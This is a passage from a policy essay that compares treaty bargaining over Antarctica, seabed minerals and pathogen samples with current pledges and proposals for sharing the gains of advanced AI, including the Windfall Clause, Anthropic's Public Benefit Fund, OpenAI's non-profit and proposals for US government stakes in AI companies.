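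Antarctica is encouraging evidence that rivals can postpone a question of ownership for decades. It is weaker evidence that such a deal can survive a valuable discovery, since nobody has shown that mining there would be profitable. States have found it harder to agree about Antarctic resources they can already use. The commission that manages fishing in the surrounding ocean created a large reserve in the Ross Sea in 2016, but through 2025 China and Russia blocked proposals for other large reserves.

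### The deep seabed

In the 1960s mining enthusiasts predicted that lumps of metal on the ocean floor, called nodules, would be worth a fortune. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters should be the common heritage of mankind. The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 adopted this principle. It gave mankind as a whole all rights to the minerals and created the International Seabed Authority to act on its behalf.

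The negotiators found ways to write terms for a resource they couldn't value. A company that wants to mine nodules has to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts that it considers equally valuable. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining company. As when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the company gains nothing by secretly making one part better, even if it knows more about the site.

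The 1982 terms also made payments depend on success. Under one option, a mining company would have paid the Authority between 35% and 70% of its net proceeds, with the share rising as its return on investment rose. Delegates used a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help estimate what a mine might earn under different terms. The payment terms were a contingent agreement about an unknown total, much like those in the formal models.

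Even behind the veil, it was clear who would do the mining, because only a few industrial countries had companies with the necessary money and technology. The convention would have required those companies to sell their technology to the Authority's mining company and accept limits on production. The US voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany didn't sign it. By late 1993 it had enough ratifications to take effect, but nearly all came from developing countries, which couldn't mine the seabed or easily fund the Authority.

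Metal prices had also been lower than expected, and commercial mining was still far off. In 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the detailed payment rates. It let groups of states on the Authority's council block decisions and offered the US a guaranteed seat there. Most industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention.

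The early bargain kept some value for poorer countries because the reserved areas and the idea of common heritage survived. But the revised terms favoured the states that could refuse to join, just as a late bargain in the two-power model favours the power that has pulled ahead. Governments had learned more about the seabed's value by 1994, but they also needed the industrial countries to take part.

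The parties are still arguing over the rest. By the end of 2025 the Authority had signed about 30 exploration contracts but none for commercial mining, because its members hadn't agreed on the rules. About 40 states wanted a pause or a ban. The 1982 agreement didn't bind the United States, the one large economy that had stayed outside it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining beyond American waters under a 1980 US law, and within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary.

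### Pathogen samples

A country that discovers a new virus has samples that vaccine makers need, and the countries where those companies are based will later have vaccines that everyone needs. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), objecting that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. In 2011 WHO's members adopted a framework for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers that receive samples promise vaccines or other help in return.

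Governments are now trying to do something similar for diseases that don't exist yet. WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its system for sharing samples and benefits to an annex. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) reports that the central promise is for participating manufacturers to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic. Negotiators can agree on a share of the eventual products without naming the disease or the medicine, so they can avoid much of the difficulty of describing an unknown resource.

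WHO member states still need to know when the promise applies. In September 2026 they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report by Ramakrishnan (2026) for the advocacy group Third World Network.

The larger dispute is over control of samples and data, and *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing proposals. Under the Africa Group's plan, countries that supply samples and data would keep control over them, and users would accept binding obligations early. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules and offer more flexible access. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft contracts that would tie access to benefit-sharing from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries objected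 that such contracts could slow research and overburden small companies.

A country loses most of its bargaining power when it hands over a sample, so it has little left to offer if it waits until a vaccine exists to negotiate its share. Countries that supply data, energy or minerals for AI could face the same problem if they accepted a vague promise to share the benefits later.

Uncertainty about where the next outbreak will occur hasn't made the pathogen talks easy. Governments don't know which disease will come next, but they already know fairly well which countries have large vaccine industries, and so which are likely to sell vaccines and which to buy them. In this respect, the talks may be a better guide than Antarctica to a worldwide agreement on AI, because most governments can already see that they won't be home to a leading AI company.

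The talks also show how representation works when there are too many parties to negotiate separately. At the meeting in November 2026, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*, Algeria spoke for the African Group, India for South-East Asia, and Indonesia for the Group for Equity. Governments authorised these arrangements, so the speakers have a better mandate than self-appointed representatives would. But the Group for Equity's 33 members include India and China, which have large vaccine industries, as well as countries with hardly any, so a contract that suits Indian manufacturers may not be the one Bangladesh would choose.

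The companies that would supply the vaccines aren't parties to the agreement and would have to sign contracts with WHO. The US left WHO in January 2026, so one of the most important governments for the vaccine industry isn't taking part in the negotiations either.

The negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. Their ninth meeting ended on 13 November without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they made what they called significant progress and planned three more sessions, in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed their aim of finishing by May 2027. Countries can't sign the Pandemic Agreement until the text is final, so it doesn't yet guarantee anyone vaccines.

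### Why these cases are only a rough guide

Three cases can't establish how much uncertainty helps or hinders agreement, because too many other things differ between them. The preface to *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zurn 1995) describes a similar problem in the wider literature, where researchers had mostly tested their ideas on single cases or small samples. Levy and colleagues also distinguish agreements that states follow from "dead letter" agreements that exist mainly on paper, and counting signatures would treat both as successes.

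Signed treaties are also a selected sample, because talks that fail or never begin leave fewer records. Suppose states try to negotiate treaties on 40 unknown resources and succeed for a quarter of them, and try the same for 10 well-understood resources and succeed for half. Historians would find ten treaties on unknown resources and only five on known ones. They might conclude that ignorance helps states agree, even though attempts involving unknown resources succeeded half as often.

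Antarctica should be considered alongside at least one visible failure, the Moon Agreement of 1979. It declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind when nobody knew what they were worth. Fewer than 20 states ever joined, and the US, Russia and China all stayed out.

The parties in these cases were established states with governments that could sign for them. Each state expected to exist long enough to benefit from the agreement or suffer from breaking it. The states could also reward cooperation through their other dealings, such as trade and defence. Few of these conditions hold for people not yet born or for AI systems that may one day have claims of their own. AI companies can sign contracts, but a company that makes a promise today may have merged, failed or come under government control by the time the promise is due.

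The treaties also involved much smaller dangers than a race for a decisive strategic advantage. A state that got poor terms in Antarctica or on the seabed lost a possible share of some minerals, but kept its territory, army and independence. No party expected to gain control over all the others. An AI agreement would be worth far more as insurance than any of these treaties. It would also be much harder to enforce, because a power that had won the race could ignore boycotts like those governments can use against unauthorised seabed mining.

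## Pledges and proposals for sharing AI's gains

No treaty covers the gains from advanced AI, but several companies and politicians have already offered to share them. These offers may contradict the claim that nobody can bargain over the gains yet, depending on whether each takes the form of a pledge, a law or a negotiated agreement. The party making a pledge sets the terms itself. A law binds companies whether or not they agree, but only where the government has jurisdiction, and a later legislature can repeal it. In a negotiated agreement, each party gives something up to get something, and normally no party can change the terms alone.

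Trammell and Ho sort proposals for sharing AI's gains by how much control they give people over capital, meaning the machines, software and companies that may come to produce most income. Charity gives recipients no control. A basic income gives them a little, because they can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares for its citizens and can vote as a shareholder, while under universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves. The table follows this order, from charity to public ownership.

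| Offer | Form | Meant to benefit | Who speaks for them | What triggers payment | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, 2020 | Pledge | Humanity | Whoever the company appoints | Profits above a set share of world output | The rates, and who spends the money |
| OpenAI's non-profit, 2025 | Pledge | Humanity | The non-profit's directors | The directors' decisions | Who receives what |
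| Anthropic's fund, October 2026 | Pledge | The public, or groups that Anthropic selects | Nobody yet named | Anthropic's decisions | Governance, eligibility and timetable |
| Sam Altman's 5% stakes, 2026 | Pledge that needs a government's help | Americans | The US government | Companies handing over shares | Whether rivals join, and what the money is for |
| President Trump's public share, June 2026 | Statement of intent | "The public" | The US government | None stated | Nearly everything |
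| Senator Sanders's 50% stake, June 2026 | Proposed law | US citizens | Congress | The bill becoming law | Whether Congress passes it |

### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a Windfall Clause, promising to give away part of any profits so large that only a major breakthrough in AI could explain them. The clause would measure profits as a share of world economic output and apply higher rates to higher profits, much as an income tax does.

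Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year, and a company promises 1% of any profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion and 20% of anything above that. If it makes $80 billion, it owes nothing. If it makes $2 trillion, it owes $9 billion on the lower band and $200 billion on the upper one, or about $26 for each of 8 billion people. A single company's windfall would have to be far larger to fund a guaranteed minimum that keeps everyone comfortable.

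The promise is cheap to make early. If the company thinks it has a 1% chance of making $2 trillion in some future year, the expected cost for that year is about $2 billion. If it waits until it has made those profits, the same promise costs $209 billion. It also doesn't need to know what the AI will produce or what anyone else wants, as long as the gains eventually appear in its accounts.

AI's gains might not appear as profits. A company that reinvests everything it earns can grow very powerful while reporting little profit. The magazine Prospect observes that OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have struggled to turn a profit, and that many people doubt Anthropic's claim to have made one in the second quarter of 2026. A clause based on profits would pay nothing until a company made one. It would also miss gains that come as political or military power, which may be the ones people most want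 to share.

O'Keefe later considered who should decide how to spend such money. *AI Benefits Post 5*, the last in his series, suggests that a company could appoint a "Benefits Group" of experts. The group could offer optional advice, hold one vote among several, make recommendations that the company follows unless someone overrides them, or have complete control. O'Keefe thinks that outside experts would be less likely to favour the company and that oversight should become stronger as the amount of money grows. He also suggests spending part of the money on independent investigations of how the company distributes the rest.

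Experts would still lack people's permission to decide for them. O'Keefe would like everyone to have a say, but finds no global institution that could give them one. Votes at the United Nations don't reflect population, and the company's own government would spend most of the money at home. Other democratic governments could reasonably speak for their citizens, but that leaves out people living under dictatorships.

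The company could try to consult people directly. An online poll would exclude those without internet access, and someone would have to translate the questions and check that nobody voted twice. O'Keefe suggests random ballots or randomly selected focus groups as partial solutions, but also asks whether a private company should design its own democratic process, which would let it choose who could hold it to account. If neither governments nor polls are suitable, the company could pick people to speak for a population. O'Keefe thinks these people could help outsiders understand the population, but not replace its elected representatives.

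### What other countries might receive

The Windfall Clause would share money, but governments may want something else. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares three things that richer countries and companies could share: the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds.

The best choice depends on why a government wants a share. If it wants better clinics and schools, cheap access to foreign systems may be enough. If it wants to build its own AI, it needs computing power, data and trained people. A recipient can spend money as it chooses, but chips and expertise may not be for sale. In a summary of the study, Clare, Manning and Dennis give the example of a shared pool of computing power, much as states jointly fund particle physics at CERN. They also mention a bond whose proceeds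 would buy shares in AI companies, with the dividends distributed internationally.

These pledges and proposals might be unnecessary if markets spread AI quickly enough. Clare and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling fast. But a free model is of little use to someone without electricity or a phone signal. Dennis and colleagues cite a projection that about 590 million people will still live in extreme poverty in 2030, only 16% fewer than when they wrote.

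Some of the options are much closer to a bargain than the Windfall Clause is, because both sides would give something and have a reason to keep to the deal. For example, a country with leading AI companies could offer other countries access to those companies' systems if they follow safety standards. Dennis and colleagues also suggest that a share in the benefits could make losing a race less bad for the loser, which is the same as the insurance argument above.

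They discuss the risk of coercion in such an exchange, which is much like the hold-up that Hart's power plant faced. A country that gave up its own AI programme and came to rely on American systems might have to accept almost any new demand, because the US could switch off access. It would be safer with benefits that are hard to withdraw, such as data centres on its own territory or shares that it already holds, but a leading state will be most reluctant to part with these.

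Dennis and colleagues recommend starting now with low-risk steps, such as paying for digital infrastructure in poorer countries, and setting up a forum to discuss the rest. They want low- and middle-income countries represented in that forum and in wider talks on governing AI. This order seems sensible, since most of the disagreement is about what to share, and only the governments concerned can say what they would accept.

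### Anthropic's fund and OpenAI's non-profit

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It cannot use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

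Shares avoid one problem with the Windfall Clause because they have value before the company makes a profit. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, puts the fund's 5% at about 847 million shares, worth roughly $80 billion at a price of $95. That would be enough for a single payment of about $10 to everyone alive or about $235 to every American. Anthropic hasn't ruled out either payment, but it hasn't said it will make any such payment.

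The growth terms could matter far more than the initial 5%. When Anthropic announced the fund, it had not explained how it would calculate the milestones or whether there was a ceiling, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* gives the baseline as the $83 offer price, which puts the first milestone at about $124.50, but the later milestones are less clear. Suppose the company's value rises tenfold. If each milestone is 50% above the last, the company passes five and the fund's stake could reach 15%. If each milestone adds half of the original value, the company passes 18 and the stake could reach 41%. On the second reading, the fund would own all of Anthropic by the time the company's value had risen 25-fold, so there would have to be a ceiling.

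The board could also add nothing. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), two groups elect the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees choose their own successors, elects four. Shareholders elect the other three, and the company's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of that vote. The people whom the fund might help have no vote in either process unless they are shareholders.

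These arrangements could still help the promise last, because a board that mainly answered to investors would have a strong reason to keep the extra shares. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to its mission gained the trust's shares. But experts quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think the company has wide freedom to judge whether it is benefiting the public. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly.

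Anthropic made the fund a company that it wholly owns, rather than a charity, so that it could switch between forms of giving. That flexibility is useful when nobody knows what AI will do to jobs. But full ownership also means that Anthropic controls the fund that carries out its promise, unless the fund's rules provide otherwise. In October Anthropic said it would give more details of the fund's governance in the coming months. UA.News reported in November that the fund had received its shares, but Faisal wrote on 21 November that it had not yet given away any of the money.

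Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) reports that this includes 80% of the co-founders' holdings, which they have pledged, and shares pledged by about half of the employees, which the company matches. UA.News reports that much of the employees' money will probably go to organisations connected with AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give. These may be good choices, but the donors make them, and the public has no more say than in any other private donation.

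A year earlier, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) announced a different arrangement, in which OpenAI's non-profit would keep control of the company and hold shares in it worth more than $100 billion. Formally, this is a stronger position than that of Anthropic's fund, because the non-profit controls the company rather than being controlled by it. But the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 shows how weak that control may be when staff and investors disagree with the board. The non-profit was also starting a $50 million grant programme, equal to about 0.05% of the value of its shares.

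### Public ownership

A sovereign wealth fund would give the shares to a government. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed a bill that would make AI companies give 50% of their shares to the US government. According to Prospect, he argues that citizens should share in the wealth because the companies built their systems from the collective work of writers, artists and other creators. The same month, Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". He promised the public would become very rich but gave no figure. Altman has suggested that OpenAI give 5% of its shares to a US fund, and that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same.

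If the companies were worth $10 trillion together and their shares returned 4% a year, Altman's 5% would bring in $20 billion a year, or about $60 for each American. Sanders's 50% would bring in about $590 each. By comparison, Alaska's oil and mining fund pays each resident around $1,000 a year. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so even the larger stake would replace less than 2% of their wages.

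This comparison is a little unfair to the proposals, because companies whose AI could replace most workers would presumably be worth much more than $10 trillion. If they were worth ten times as much, Sanders's stake would pay about $5,900 a year. Like the Windfall Clause, a stake adjusts to the total, so no one has to predict it.

Owning shares in AI companies could make a government less willing to restrain them. Prospect suggests that Altman may see a 5% stake as a good price for protection from regulation, and points out that Norway still issues oil and gas licences in the Arctic. If a government held 5% of companies worth $10 trillion, a safety rule that cut their value by a tenth would cost it $50 billion. If it held 50%, the rule would cost it $500 billion. But a government with half of the voting shares could also insist on caution from inside the company. Trammell and Ho count this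 influence as an advantage of sovereign wealth funds over a basic income.

If Altman's offer is meant to secure lighter regulation in exchange for shares in AI companies, it is closer to a bargain than to a gift. American voters at least elect the people who would negotiate for them. But voters would also bear much of the risk if the government gave up too much safety for too little money.

People in other countries would get nothing from any of the three proposals. This is a particular problem for Sanders's argument, because AI companies trained their systems on work from all over the world, and a Nigerian novelist whose books they used has the same claim as an American one. Her government could tax AI companies that do business in Nigeria, or buy their shares at the market price. Norway's fund already owns more than 2% of all European shares, which it bought without negotiating a treaty.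 But it had more than $2 trillion of oil wealth to invest, and most governments have far less.

A tax would avoid some of the conflicts that come with ownership. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) find that if AI displaces human labour, governments could at first rely mainly on taxing what people buy. If AI systems later used a growing share of resources themselves, governments might have to tax the systems directly. They compare this to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow. The best rate depends on how heavily people discount the future, so the present generation would still be setting it for later generations.

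### Giving people the shares

The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that Musk responded to Anthropic's fund by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public". In Trammell and Ho's terms, this would be a small amount of universal basic capital. The fund's 847 million shares would provide about two and a half for each American, or one for every nine people in the world.

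Trammell and Ho give several reasons why a government might hand out capital instead of cash. People might save too little of a cash income, perhaps because they had grown used to living on wages. Wide ownership might also prevent a few very rich people from having too much political influence. They add that governments could restrict sales to stop people from selling their shares as some Russians sold their vouchers.

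Faisal describes the fund's holding as Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but, according to Zinner, no vote on general matters. Someone with two and a half of them would receive any dividends but have no say in running the company.

Trammell and Ho also describe an extreme version in which citizens own particular machines and can shut them down, much as workers can strike. They acknowledge that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous. Unlike the other proposals, it would give people whose work is no longer needed something to withhold. Trammell and Ho think it may be too pessimistic to assume that people without such leverage would lose their income, since rich countries have long supported elderly and disabled people. But in those countries, most voters still work or expect to grow old themselves.

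### Who has actually negotiated

The people who would benefit from these offers took no part in setting the terms, whereas Anthropic's suppliers helped set the terms of their own deals with the company. Zinner describes an agreement under which the chip maker AMD would buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as it delivered chips and Anthropic put them to use. AMD paid $2.5 billion when Anthropic went public, and up to $2.5 billion more depends on further milestones. Google had offered another $20 billion of financing, subject to conditions. It bought about $10 billion of shares in November, which left $10 billion available.

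These are contingent agreements over the gains from AI. The parties could sign them without knowing how large the gains would be, because they agreed on a price per share. Their own executives and lawyers represented them, and a court can enforce the contracts. Companies that supply something Anthropic needs can therefore already bargain quite well.

The suppliers' new shares are also Class N, so they have no more votes than the public benefit fund. But the suppliers also have contracts that set out when Anthropic can draw on their money and what happens if it fails to pay its rent. Zinner cautions that this doesn't show any supplier has used its rights to pressure the company. Still, AMD could sue if Anthropic broke their contract, whereas it is hard to see who could sue if the board never added the extra 2% to the fund, because the board never promised to.

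Most governments are somewhere between AMD's position and that of the fund's future recipients. They can offer markets, data and sometimes minerals, but Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that rivalry between the US and China limits what they can get in return. Both powers treat AI as a matter of national security and control who may have it. A country that can choose between American and Chinese suppliers has some leverage, though it may come under pressure to take a side. Wiaterek and Snoeij want poorer countries to work out together what they could demand, before the most disruptive effects of AI arrive.

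In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments. As announced, neither commits the two countries to share any of AI's benefits, and the subject is apparently not part of the talks. The dialogue could take it up later, and the two-power model suggests that both countries would gain from doing so while neither is far ahead. Everyone else would then depend on what the two governments chose to ask for on their behalf.
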